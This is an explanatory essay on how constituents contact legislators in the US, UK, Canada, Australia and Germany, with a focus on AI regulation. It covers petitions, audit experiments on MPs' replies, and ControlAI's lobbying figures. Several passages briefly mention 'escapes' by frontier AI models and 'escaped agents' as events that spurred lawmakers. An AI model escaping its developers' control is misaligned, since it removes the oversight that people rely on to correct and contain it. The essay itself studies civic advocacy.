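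There is stronger evidence for the surge in calls to the Senate in early 2025. Senators said the Senate was receiving 1,600 calls a minute, up from the usual 40, according to CBS News. PBS's *Senate offices receive unusually high volume of calls in Trump's first weeks* (2025) reported that an internal memo warned Senate staff of an "unusually high volume of inbound calls" and possible busy signals. The memo is especially useful evidence because it was written to help manage the phones, not to impress anyone. But the callers were angry about Trump's appointments and executive orders, not AI.

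Congress became more active after the elections. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders pointed to the summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They also cited polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

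*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had also produced by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

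Calls from constituents may have encouraged some of these members. But the members had also read about the breaches, heard the heads of AI companies ask for rules, and just finished an election campaign in which voters could raise AI with them directly, so they could have learned that people were worried without any calls.

### Where a call could matter next

A call is most likely to help when the member is free to vote against the party, the vote is close and has a known date, and the office counts calls. The new House may meet the first condition on AI. Democrats will control it from January, but Smalley describes the White House as firmly opposed to regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, an override needs 290 votes in the House, including about 30 Republicans if all Democrats support it. Seven Republicans have joined the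 caucus, and the main risk they would face for defying the president is a primary challenge.

Congressional leaders have not yet scheduled a vote, and the sponsors of this year's bills will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Until there is a date for a vote, a caller can ask a Republican member to co-sponsor the SAFE AI Act once it becomes a bill. This is a smaller request than asking for a vote against the president, and the caller can check whether the member has done it.

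Callers can also make their calls easier to count and remember by explaining how a bill would affect their area. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91% of congressional staff surveyed said this information would be helpful, but only 9% said they received it often.

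## How citizens reach members of parliament

When an American phones a congressional office about a bill, staff usually just add the call to a tally. A British MP's office can also forward a citizen's message to the responsible minister, whose department should reply within four weeks. This is useful on AI because ministers decide whether Britain gets a law on frontier models, though their replies mostly restate existing policy.

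### Why the office asks for an address

British MPs act for everyone who lives in their constituency, including people who voted against them, and generally for nobody else. According to a House of Commons Library guide to casework, MPs by convention do not interfere in one another's dealings with constituents. Their offices ask for a postal address because an email address doesn't show where the sender lives.

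The convention that MPs deal only with their own constituents is a courtesy, and nobody has defined it precisely. w4mp's *Protocol clarified on representing constituents*, a guide for MPs' staff, leaves staff to judge whether to help someone who feels unable to approach their own MP, and otherwise advises forwarding the letter to the right office. Someone who emails all 650 MPs about AI can therefore expect only one to deal with it. But anyone may write to a member of the House of Lords or send evidence to a select committee.

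An MP who is also a minister does not table written questions or speak against government policy, but can still take up a constituent's concern in a private letter or meeting.

### Small offices, full inboxes

Nobody has reliable national figures on MPs' mail. Lilly, in *Casework Crisis*, blames this on a system that treats MPs like 650 small businesses. A staff member told her that an office which might have expected 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s can now get twice that. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, gave PoliticsHome a similar figure of more than 500 a week. Another PoliticsHome article claims that most MPs get well over 200 a day, about three times as many, and that MPs in the 1950s and 1960s received 12 to 15 letters a week. The two lower current figures are probably more reliable, since they come from people describing their own inboxes.

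About 3,500 people work for MPs, according to *A brief history of taking the constituent seriously*, published by IPSA, which funds MPs' offices. That is five or six per office, while a member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent full-time staff. But British constituencies are much smaller. The Library's average of 73,000 constituents matches the number of registered voters, and including children and other non-voters brings it to a little over 100,000 people. A British office therefore has roughly one staff member for every 20,000 residents, compared with one for every 42,000 in a fully staffed House office.

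MPs' staff change often. PoliticsHome reports that only 36% of those employed in February 2020 were still in post four years later, although there was no general election in between. A campaigner who has spent a year getting to know an MP's researcher may have to start again with someone new.

MPs' offices divide their mail into casework, meaning help with an individual's problem, and messages about policy. For its *New report* (2025), the charity mySociety analysed 5,400 messages sent through its website WriteToThem. Campaigning dominated the mail to MPs, while casework was more common in the mail to local councillors. Lilly found that staff generally deal first with people who need specific and sometimes urgent help, so an email about superintelligence usually has to wait behind casework.

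Alex Parsons, a researcher at mySociety, suggested to Lilly that offices also prefer casework because backbenchers have so little power over policy that they find helping individuals more rewarding. MPs can see the result when they get a constituent's pension paid, but they seldom can when they write to a minister about frontier AI.

### One email about frontier AI

Suppose a teacher emails her MP, a government backbencher, to ask whether AISI should have a legal right to examine frontier models before release. She gives her address and asks the MP to put the question to the minister.

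A staff member checks the address, sends an acknowledgement and files the email under policy. If the office already has the party's line on AI, the teacher may receive only that. In one study of emails to MPs about policy, 63% of MPs sent a holding reply but only 46% sent a substantive one, according to a column on PoliticsHome. Because the teacher asked for something specific, the office can forward her email to the minister with a short covering letter, which takes a few minutes.

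The letter goes to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where an official drafts an answer. One department said in a written answer published by UK Parliament that a correspondence manager checks each draft before it goes to the minister. The deadline for replying to an MP should be no more than 20 working days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025*. The minister replies to the MP, who forwards the reply to the teacher.

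She will probably learn that existing regulators oversee most AI and that AISI works with the developers voluntarily. Departments received 181,927 letters from MPs and peers in 2025, almost 500 a day, and officials assemble the replies from lines their department has already approved. Watts (2026), in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, says officials have to produce "a response that is approved, defensible and on time". Watts drafted about 100 such replies as a civil servant and saw people write back repeatedly because nobody had answered their question. He is now a consultant on public services, so he has some stake in reform.

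The teacher could also have written to the department herself. The government's *Government Correspondence Hub* gives the same target of 20 working days for replies to the public. But a minister normally signs the reply to an MP, while an official usually answers a member of the public. The MP's office also has to read both letters when the teacher goes through the MP.

### A question, a signature or a speech

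The teacher could get more out of the same email by asking the MP to do something in public.

MPs can put **written questions** to ministers, who usually answer within about a week when the Commons is sitting. Constituents can suggest the wording. In March 2023 an MP asked whether the government would respond to an open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Paul Scully, then a technology minister, replied 18 days later that it was important to hear from industry and that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were real. The teacher should ask something harder to avoid, such as how many models AISI tested before their release that year.

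MPs can table an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion with no date set for debate, and other MPs can sign it. The House debates hardly any of these motions. Ministers don't sign them, and some other MPs refuse to sign any because they think the motions are a waste of time. Signing is easy, so a signature is weak evidence of how an MP would vote, but it helps campaigners decide whom to approach next.

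To give a speech, an MP needs a debate on a suitable subject, such as the one Ben Lake secured on advanced AI. An email that arrives the week before the debate, with a local example, gives a busy MP something to say. Afterwards the constituent can look up the speech in Hansard, the official record.

None of these three actions requires the government to change its policy, but each puts the MP's interest on record, which forwarding a letter does not. A backbencher can take all three without defying the whips.

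### The argument over template emails

Campaign groups often write the email for their supporters, who enter a postcode and press send. ControlAI offers a tool like this for emails about AI. MPs complain that these emails crowd out their other messages. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, is one of the most useful people for AI campaigners to reach. She told the House in November 2025 that her constituents did not expect her to spend her time managing an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam" and messages from Russian and Chinese bots (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Technology*).

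MPs' offices treat identical messages as one. Bradley explained on his website as an MP that he could get hundreds of identical emails and could usually send only a standard response. He posted his answers to the most common ones. w4mp's *Everyday Tasks*, an old guide for MPs' staff, says staff don't have to answer every message, particularly a "round robin" sent to many MPs. WriteToThem also blocks mass mailings, even though it helps people write to their representatives (WriteToThem's *Questions and answers*).

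38 Degrees, a British campaign group that built such tools early, defends them. Priestley (2026) writes in *How does 38 Degrees use AI in our communications?* that they have helped the group's supporters to "break down barriers to democracy". Many people have never written to a politician and wouldn't know how to begin. Big Issue's *Here's how you can write to your MP and what it can achieve* accepts that templates make letter-writing accessible and collective, but warns that they can also count against a campaign.

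An MP who receives three hundred identical emails learns that three hundred constituents care enough to click, which is worth knowing in a marginal seat. But the office has no reason to write three hundred different answers. A supporter who adds two sentences about a local hospital or employer makes it harder for staff to file the email with the rest. Not every MP ignores policy mail. Lizzi Collinge, a Labour MP, told Lilly that writing individual answers takes time but helps her think through an issue.

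AI may soon make it useless to distinguish template emails from personal ones. Watts expects ministers to receive more letters because AI makes drafting them almost effortless, and a campaign could give every supporter a differently worded email. MPs are automating their side too, and Reader defends using ChatGPT for casework as long as a human decides what to send. It would then matter more to show that a message comes from a real constituent, which a meeting does better than an email.

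### Phoning, visiting and joining the party

Phone calls are a minor channel in Britain. UK Parliament's *Contacting your MP* recommends them for simple questions, which may get a faster answer by phone than by letter. Callers reach a staff member or voicemail. Offices can count calls for and against a bill, as congressional offices do, but a count is less useful to an MP whose whips have already decided how the party will vote.

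Most MPs also hold surgeries, where they meet constituents in person or online. Staff book the appointments, which are usually about housing, immigration or benefits, but a constituent can ask to talk about AI. The MP might agree on the spot to write to the minister or table a question. US congressional staff rank a constituent's visit above every other kind of contact, and a visit is probably just as valuable in Britain, where the constituent only has to travel across town. The MP may have ten minutes for each person, so it helps to bring a single request, written on one page.

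Citizens can also influence an MP by joining the MP's party. Local members help choose the candidate for the next election, though party headquarters can restrict the list, and they vote in leadership contests. They also meet the MP at branch meetings and can propose motions on AI for the party conference. Selection by local members is roughly the closest British equivalent to an American primary, but far fewer people take part. Joining is a slow way to exert influence, requires a subscription and is no use to someone who strongly dislikes the party. But a handful of active members may matter more to an MP in a safe seat than hundreds of emails from voters who will support the party regardless.

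### The same channels in Canada, Australia and Germany

Canadian and Australian members also expect people to contact their own member first, and staff in their local offices handle most calls and casework. Canadians can post letters to their MP in Ottawa for free. Canadian MPs can ask the government to answer a written question within 45 days. Australian ministers have no firm deadline for answering written questions from the lower house, but a senator who has waited 30 days for an answer can demand an explanation in the chamber, which is another reason for Australians to write to their senators about AI. In both countries party members usually choose local candidates, though a Canadian party leader can refuse to endorse the winner.

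Germans have more choice of whom to contact, because many members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, come from party lists, and several from different parties may have offices nearby. Members hold surgeries much as British MPs do. Each member may also put four written questions a month to the government, which normally has a week to answer. If a member takes up a citizen's question about frontier AI, the answer could arrive sooner than a letter from a British minister would. People can also question members publicly on abgeordnetenwatch.de, a website run by a non-profit organisation, where everyone can see who doesn't answer.

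### E-petitions

All four countries run official petition sites. The British entry in the table follows UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, and the others give the rules as they stood in 2025.

| Parliament | Signatures and time allowed | What the government must do | Who decides on a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 10,000 for a reply, 100,000 for a possible debate; six months | Reply in writing | The Petitions Committee |
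| Canada (House of Commons) | 500; between 30 and 120 days, as the petitioner chooses | Reply within 45 days after an MP presents it | Nobody; a petition does not lead to a debate |
| Australia (House of Representatives) | One; four weeks | Reply, normally within 90 days, if the committee refers it to a minister | A petition does not by itself lead to a debate |
| Germany (Bundestag) | 30,000 for a public hearing; six weeks | Give its view if the committee asks | The Petitions Committee decides on the hearing |

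A British petition can lead to a debate that a minister has to answer, usually in Westminster Hall, while an Australian one typically leads to a letter, even though Britain's signature requirements look the strictest and Australia's the most generous. Canadians need an MP to authorise a petition before the public can sign it, so petitioning at least puts them in touch with one. In Germany, the petitions committee examines even a petition with a single signature and explains its decision.

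The British committee has up to 11 backbenchers. It almost always grants a debate to a petition with 100,000 signatures, unless MPs have debated the subject recently or soon will. Before a petition reaches that number, the committee can invite the petitioner to give evidence or ask another committee to investigate. Only petitions on Parliament's own site count, so no one has to reply to a petition on a commercial site, however many people sign it. Parliament's site shows how many people have signed in each constituency. If spread evenly, 100,000 signatures would come to about 154 per MP.

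**What AI petitions have achieved.** British petitions about AI get the most signatures when they concern its effects on jobs, creative work or the local environment. *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* (Pownall) passed 10,000 signatures within three days of its publication on 26 October 2026. It had 28,882 by 22 November, but the government had not yet posted a reply. *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation* had 14,343 signatures in June (Parallel Parliament, 2025), enough to require a government reply but far too few for a debate.

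A third petition, which asks for a law requiring AI companies to disclose their training data, also passed 10,000 signatures. The government replied that ministers were already reviewing how creators could control the use of their work and that the review would consider the petition's proposal, but it did not promise a law. ACID, a trade body for designers, reprinted the reply in *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators' rights* and told its supporters that they needed 100,000 signatures "for this to be taken seriously".

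Petitions about the most dangerous AI have attracted few signatures. In June 2026, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (Woolley) had 63, and a petition supporting a private member's bill on AI regulation had 36 (UK Parliament). *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* (UK Parliament) closed with 85. The June counts predate most of the publicity about that summer's escaped agents, but *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* (Bailey), published on 16 October, still had only 212 signatures in November.

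The petitions site does not promote petitions, so the number of signatures depends largely on whether an organisation with a mailing list or a well-known person shares the link. A low count therefore does not show that hardly anyone in Britain worries about superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter supporting a ban, which is more people than had signed Woolley's petition in June. Still, a campaigner who cannot find an audience first should probably not start with a petition, because an MP can look up the count and see how small it is.

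A petition to the UK Parliament has to name an action that the government or the Commons could take, and officials reject some AI petitions before they open. They rejected one that asked Britain to start an international coalition against superintelligence because they found the request unclear (UK Parliament's *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence*). They rejected another, which asked for independent experts to brief Parliament on AI's existential risk, because neither the government nor Parliament was directly responsible for the matter (UK Parliament). They accepted Woolley's petition, which asked the government to seek a global agreement. Officials also reject a petition if an open one already asks for the same thing, so a badly worded petition can block a better one for up to six months.

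Experienced petitioners care less about the thresholds than ACID does. For *E-petitioning Parliament*, Martin (2025) interviewed 16 people behind five animal welfare petitions, along with six MPs and a peer who had supported them. The petitioners put more effort into winning over individual MPs than into reaching 10,000 or 100,000 signatures or dealing with the Petitions Committee, and those relationships continued to help their campaigns in other ways. But all five petitions had already passed 10,000 signatures, and animal welfare is among the most popular subjects on the site. These campaigners therefore had an easier task than someone asking an MP to support a treaty on superintelligence.

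## What experiments show about contacting members of parliament

The animal welfare petitioners whom Martin interviewed put most of their effort into winning over individual MPs. A constituent who does the same can hope that the MP will reply, say something in public, vote differently, or help to change government policy. Researchers outside the United States have mostly studied replies, because they are the easiest to count. They usually run audit studies, in which legislators receive comparable messages that differ in one respect, such as the writer's opinion. These studies are good evidence of whom legislators answer, but they don't show whether the messages changed legislators' minds.

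### Who gets a reply

*Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents* (Bischof, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a British team recruited real constituents instead of inventing them, as many audit studies do. The team looked for pairs of people who lived in the same constituency, disagreed about a policy, and were both willing to send their MP a standard letter stating their real view. It began with students, but they agreed with one another too often, so the team had them recruit family and friends as well. In total, 291 people sent 624 emails to 102 MPs on nine issues.

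*When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026) tested the hypotheses that MPs would respond more to constituents who agreed with the policy of the MP's party, and would write more about themselves and less about the party when answering them. It found little evidence for either. According to Politics Home, loyal MPs and rebels replied at similar rates, as did MPs in safe and marginal seats. Politics Home also notes that American studies have found that agreement does matter. The sample depended on where the volunteers lived, and a study of 102 MPs could miss a small difference. Still, the study gives people who disagree with their MP's party about AI no reason to expect worse treatment.

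A larger experiment did find some favouritism. In late 2020, Schakel, Baumann and colleagues emailed every member of the British, German and Dutch parliaments about the pandemic, using invented senders who varied in ethnicity, social class and party (*How political and social constituent traits affect the responsiveness of legislators*, 2024). Across the three countries, members sent slightly more and better replies to supporters of their own party and to people who seemed upper middle class. The sender's ethnicity made no difference.

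The two results are compatible, since Schakel's senders said which party they supported, while Bischof's volunteers only gave an opinion on a policy. Members may care more about keeping a supporter than about whether a constituent agrees with them on a policy. Some British MPs may also be more partisan than others. *Does (non-)localness affect MPs’ levels of responsiveness* reports a British experiment, also about the pandemic, in which MPs with local roots treated everyone alike, while those without local roots replied more to their own party's supporters. This difference needs to be tested again, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

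**Mentioning a vote.** In May 2013, four months before a German election, Bol, Gschwend and colleagues emailed members of the Bundestag under invented names for *The importance of personal vote intentions for the responsiveness of legislators* (2021). Each sender said he normally voted for another party and asked about the member's most important political project. Half the members read that he admired their own work and might vote for them personally, and the other half that he admired their party's work and might vote for the party.

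Of the 494 members analyzed, 67% of those offered a personal vote replied, compared with 59% of those offered a party vote. With about 250 members in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. The evidence is firmer for members who had won a district. Their chance of replying to the offer of a personal vote was 71%, at least 12 points higher than the chance for district members offered a party vote or list members offered either. On average, the offer of a personal vote didn't make list members more likely to reply. The exception was list members who had narrowly lost a district and presumably wanted to win it next time. Their estimated chance of replying to that offer was 86%, but the estimate is based on few members.

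An undecided voter who writes about AI might therefore mention being undecided, at least to a member who depends on local votes. But every sender in the German experiment offered a vote of some kind, so the results don't show how members treat someone who doesn't mention voting.

**Constituency and list members.** In Scotland and Wales, too, members elected by constituencies answer more of their mail than members elected from party lists, Parsons and Rumbul report in *Evidence from Scotland and Wales*. The website WriteToThem asks its users, a few weeks after they write to a member, whether they have had a reply. From 2005 to 2017 it collected about 20,400 answers about members of the Scottish Parliament and 5,400 about members of the Welsh assembly. Both bodies had both kinds of member at the time.

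| Parliament | Constituency members' lead in replies | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 19 points | 15 to 24 points |
| Wales | 19 points | 7 to 30 points |
| Scotland, only members who moved from a list to a constituency | 17 points | 10 to 24 points |

These figures adjust for differences such as age, gender and time in office. The last row is the most persuasive because it compares the same people in two jobs. However, the few members who moved the other way showed no consistent change, and nobody assigned members to their jobs at random. Parsons and Rumbul also didn't know what people had written about. If constituency members get more requests for practical help and list members get more arguments about policy, that difference may explain the gap.

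The Welsh figure is out of date because all members of the Senedd have been elected from party lists since May 2026. They can no longer leave constituents' mail to a constituency colleague, so they may answer more of it than earlier list members did.

### Why a reply is not influence

Members also answer questions about things they cannot change. For *Communication Without Legislation?* (2017), Umit emailed 2,133 members of the national parliaments of Finland, France, Germany, Ireland and the UK in November 2014, again under invented names. Half were asked about immigration in general, and half about immigration from the European Union, which national parliaments could not control because EU law guaranteed free movement.

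Overall, 46% of members replied to the general question and 45% to the one about the EU. Replies to the EU question were just as quick and just as long, and only French members were clearly less willing to answer it. Reply rates varied far more by country than by question. More than 70% of British MPs replied, but fewer than 20% of French ones did. Some French members' published addresses no longer existed or led to full inboxes.

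About 70% of those who answered the EU question explained that they or their parliament had no control over the matter. They were being helpful, and perhaps protecting their own votes, but they could not change the rule. A British MP is in a similar position when a constituent writes about a model that a company is training in California. The MP may reply promptly and thoughtfully but can do very little about it.

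Staff write many replies, often from the party's standard text, so the MP may never have seen the message. An MP who never answers may still mention the subject to a minister, or remember it when a colleague asks for support on an amendment. Campaigners who judge MPs by their replies may therefore give up on some who are persuadable and spend too long on others whose offices are merely well organised.

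AI-written mail makes replies an even poorer guide. In an American experiment from 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that state legislators answered letters written by GPT-3, an early language model, almost as often as letters written by people. Today's models write much better. Many of the British MPs in Bischof's study sent automatic replies saying they would answer fully only after checking the sender's address. This check can stop invented constituents, but not real ones who use a chatbot to write the email.

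### Does contact change what members say?

Jack Blumenau's 2021 study of UK e-petitions gives the best evidence on how constituents influence what MPs say in parliament. Blumenau compared MPs using the number of signatures from each constituency. MPs were more likely to argue for a petition in debate if more of their constituents had signed it, according to Poliscidata's *Online Petitions Boost MP Advocacy Despite Party Constraints*. They also responded more to constituents' views on an issue when there was an active petition about it.

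Poliscidata's summary gives no figure for how much more often these MPs spoke. It describes the link as clearly causal, which is too strong because nobody assigned signatures at random. People who sign a petition may also write to their MP, join a campaign group or talk to the local paper, and any of these could prompt a speech. An MP who already supports a petition can also promote it locally and so attract more signatures.

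Party discipline limited the effect, as MPs followed their party's position even when many constituents had signed a petition against it. A petition is therefore most likely to produce a speech from an MP whose party agrees with it or hasn't taken a position. Signatures for a frontier AI law would probably influence a Liberal Democrat more than a Labour backbencher whose ministers oppose such a law.

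MPs' accounts suggest that letters matter at least as much as signatures. *The value of ‘between-election’ political participation* (Matthews, 2021) reports a survey of 64 MPs conducted in 2018 and 2019. Most had attended a debate on a petition. When asked why, 81% cited letters from constituents and 46% cited the petition's popularity in their constituency. Thirty per cent had tabled a written or oral question inspired by a petition.

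Matthews also interviewed 15 MPs and 17 officials. One official said that "an absolute deluge of Parliamentary Questions" arrived each Monday on whatever constituents had raised at Friday's surgeries, sometimes on issues nobody had mentioned for months. This is one person's impression, but the official saw questions from many MPs and had no obvious reason to flatter constituents. It also fits what the MPs said, since nearly all of them thought talking in person was the best way for a constituent to be heard. One said that a constituent's visit could open an MP's eyes to an issue in a way that a petition rarely did.

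In a Canadian field experiment, Seth Wynes and colleagues (2021) tested whether emails from constituents led members of parliament (MPs) to post more tweets in favour of climate action. More messages made only a marginal difference. Canada's parties had all discussed climate change in detail in their election programmes, so their MPs may have had little left to decide. Few parties have an equally settled position on superintelligence, so their MPs may be easier to persuade, but the Canadian experiment didn't test this.

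One MP told Matthews that "ten seconds putting a point to the Prime Minister" was worth more than 20 minutes in Westminster Hall, where most petition debates take place. Someone who wants an MP to speak about AI might therefore ask them to question the prime minister, with a speech in Westminster Hall as the second choice.

### Nine emails per MP

The largest British experiment on getting people to write to their MPs took place in July 2019. The People's Vote campaign wanted a second referendum on Brexit. It chose 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not voted for one, and randomly assigned four-fifths of them to receive an email asking them to write to their MP. The rest received no email, but could still use the letter-writing tool on the campaign's website.

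*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that 3,373 of the roughly 95,500 people who got the campaign's email (3.5%) used the tool within a week, compared with 29 of the roughly 23,900 who didn't get it (0.1%). The paper estimates that the email produced 3,344 additional messages, but this subtracts the 29 without adjusting for the comparison group being only a quarter as large. The correct figure is about 3,260, which makes little practical difference.

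Some of these people might have written anyway in another way. The researchers checked WriteToThem and found no drop in its traffic, so most of the messages were probably new. They couldn't see letters or emails that people sent directly.

The campaign also tested different wordings. Telling people that time was short made no difference. Telling them that their MP had not supported a referendum made no difference on average, but it encouraged past donors and, if anything, discouraged other supporters. A group campaigning on AI could easily apply this by mentioning the MP's position only in its emails to donors.

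The 3,260 messages went to 346 MPs, about nine each. Students who had worked in MPs' offices told Bischof and colleagues that an MP normally got roughly 100 items of mail a day, so nine would have been less than 2% of a week's mail. Staff might have noticed them but would hardly have been overwhelmed. The email also worked better in places where more people had voted to leave the EU. MPs there heard more from people whose views were less typical of the constituency, which is a good reason for MPs not to assume that their mail reflects local opinion.

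At the time the campaign thought it was only seven MPs short of a majority in the Commons, but it didn't get its referendum. The experiment measured what supporters did and could not show whether any MP changed position. Because the campaign assigned individual supporters at random, almost every MP on its list would have had some who received the email and some who did not, which left no group of MPs without the extra mail to compare with the rest. The paper cites an earlier British experiment in which MPs answered 91% of emails, so most of the 3,373 probably got a reply.

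### Votes under a whip

A study of Brexit suggests that MPs usually lose few votes by disagreeing with constituents on an issue. People who disagreed with their MP about Brexit were only 3 percentage points less likely to vote for that MP, according to Poliscidata. If 1,000 constituents felt as strongly about AI, an MP who ignored them would lose about 30 votes. *Members of Parliament are minimally accountable for their issue stances* (2021) reports that MPs' own estimates of the effect were about as small, and the effect should have been unusually large for Brexit.

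So an MP may reply to win a vote, as the German experiment suggests, and still have little electoral reason to defy the whips. A constituent who wants the MP to rebel needs to offer a better reason, such as a convincing argument or evidence that colleagues are rebelling too.

The American experiments that found an effect on votes took place in state legislatures, where members could more easily vote as they liked. If someone repeated them in the House of Commons on a whipped AI bill and found that MPs who received emails voted just like those who didn't, the result would not show that writing to MPs is useless.

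One reason is that MPs often use their influence before the vote. If emails persuaded 30 government backbenchers to tell their whips that they could not support a clause exempting developers from outside testing, ministers might remove the clause, and the whole party would then vote for the amended bill. The experiment would find no effect, because MPs who received no emails would also vote for the amended bill. Something similar happened in the welfare rebellion of 2025.

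Rebels are also rare, which makes an effect hard to detect. Suppose researchers divide Labour's 308 or so backbenchers into two equal groups, and 2% of those who receive no emails rebel. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if about 9% of those who receive emails rebelled. It would usually miss a rise from 2% to 4%, even though those three extra rebels could decide a close vote if the government had a smaller majority than Labour's.

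A free vote would be a much better test because MPs can act on what they hear. An amendment that MPs choose whether to sign, such as Alex Sobel's shutdown clause, would also be a much better test, since researchers could count the signatures before the whips became involved. If emails didn't change even these decisions, campaigners should take the result seriously rather than explain away every disappointing result by saying that the influence must have been private.

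### Does contact change policy?

In the survey by Matthews, only 23% of the MPs who responded thought petitions affected government policy, though 66% agreed they were a useful way for the public to make concerns heard. Only one MP in ten took part, and because the Petitions Committee hosted the research, those who did may have been more interested in petitions than their colleagues. If so, the share of all MPs who think petitions affect policy could be even lower. More than half of today's MPs first entered Parliament in 2024, after the survey, and may think differently.

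The interviews explain some of the doubt. One MP summed up the government's usual response as "there, there, we've heard you". Others worried that campaign groups led people to expect a change in the law when they would get only a debate. Several thought that petitions amplified people who were already good at being heard. One said half of their city emailed constantly and the other half hardly ever did.

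A more hopeful case in the interviews is a long and moving debate on funding for brain tumour research. An official was "reasonably sure" that the minister had announced something after it that wasn't in the prepared speech. Others gave part of the credit to Tessa Jowell, a former Labour minister who had a brain tumour and had drawn attention to the disease. The petition led to the debate, but it's impossible to say what the government would have done without it.

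Less dramatic effects may be more common. One MP pointed out that a minister who has to respond to a debate will first ask officials difficult questions about the policy. If the officials have no good answers, the minister may start to look for a better policy, though probably not immediately.

Letters to MPs may have helped pass a major law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite a study by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, who argue that Friends of the Earth's campaign of contacting MPs was pivotal in winning parliamentary support for the Act. Childs works for Friends of the Earth, so he knows the campaign well but has an interest in its reputation. The government eventually adopted the idea as its own bill, which made it far easier to pass. Supporters of a frontier AI law would need to persuade ministers to adopt their proposal in the same way.

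An experiment can't settle this kind of question, because a country has only one government and researchers can't expose half of it to a campaign and compare it with the other half. Instead, they have to reconstruct who changed their mind, when, and what that person had just read or heard. Ministers who are willing to explain may still prefer to credit evidence rather than pressure.

### The missing experiment

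None of these studies outside the United States randomly chose which members would hear from real constituents about a bill and then tracked those members' questions, speeches and votes. The People's Vote campaign could have done this with its existing supporters by randomly choosing half of the constituencies, rather than individual supporters, and emailing supporters there a month before those elsewhere.

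A campaign on AI could do the same today. Its supporters would write to one group of MPs first, in their own words, and ask for something an MP can do, such as tabling a written question about AISI's access to models. Researchers would count questions, speeches and signatures on amendments in both groups before supporters wrote to the second. With 300 MPs in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share asking a question from 5% to about 11%. They should also record votes, but for the reasons above they shouldn't judge the campaign on whipped votes alone.

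The experiment would have three weaknesses. MPs talk to one another, so one who received emails might persuade a colleague who did not, and the difference between the groups would then understate the effect. The campaign would also have to hold back half its supporters for a month, which it might refuse to do if a vote was close. Finally, a result about written questions would not show whether ministers changed anything after answering them.

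MPs may also object to being studied. In *Measuring MPs' responsiveness*, Campbell and Bolet (2021) say a university ethics committee rejected the first plan for their experiment with invented constituents. The committee wanted the researchers to warn every MP in advance and allow withdrawals. The researchers feared that the MPs who stayed would be unusual and would watch for fake emails. Politics Home reported that when MPs learned of such an experiment, the Speaker suggested it might be a contempt of the House.

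Real supporters who send their own opinions would avoid the worst of this problem, because they wouldn't deceive anyone about who was writing or why, and the MPs' staff would spend their time on actual constituents. The MPs still wouldn't know that researchers were counting their questions, but Parliament publishes those questions anyway.

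## Campaigns on AI risk aimed at members of parliament

Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether writing to MPs about AI changes what they do. But ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, has released unusually detailed figures on its work in Parliament. It started in late 2024 with no contacts there. By 5 May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed its statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its staff probably persuaded most of them in meetings, and constituents' emails seem to have led to very few signatures.

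### From cold emails to draft laws

ControlAI's staff began by emailing legislators who had never heard of them. Those who replied got a briefing, usually from two people, one of whom was nearly always the policy adviser García Martínez. She describes the work in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

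García Martínez then asked each legislator to sign a statement of three short paragraphs, which ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* gives in full. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, a promise Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

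The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Only 16 legislators had signed by February 2025, according to the technology site BGR. García Martínez writes that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread faster. Zac Goldsmith became the 90th supporter in November (ControlAI, 2025). The total passed 100 in December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

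Any speed-up in ControlAI's campaign came before November 2025. The campaign gained about eight signatories a month between February and November 2025, and about six a month from then until May 2026. The total was still "more than 125" at the end of July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), and the latest figure on ControlAI's website is also "over 125". By then the group was putting more of its effort into legislation, which may explain the slowdown.

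Of the 125 signatories in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after that count, so the total probably includes some people who have since left office. One version of ControlAI's published list has about 120 names, including 44 MPs, roughly 25 of them Labour. Even if all 25 voted against the government on AI, they would be far short of the 84 needed to defeat it.

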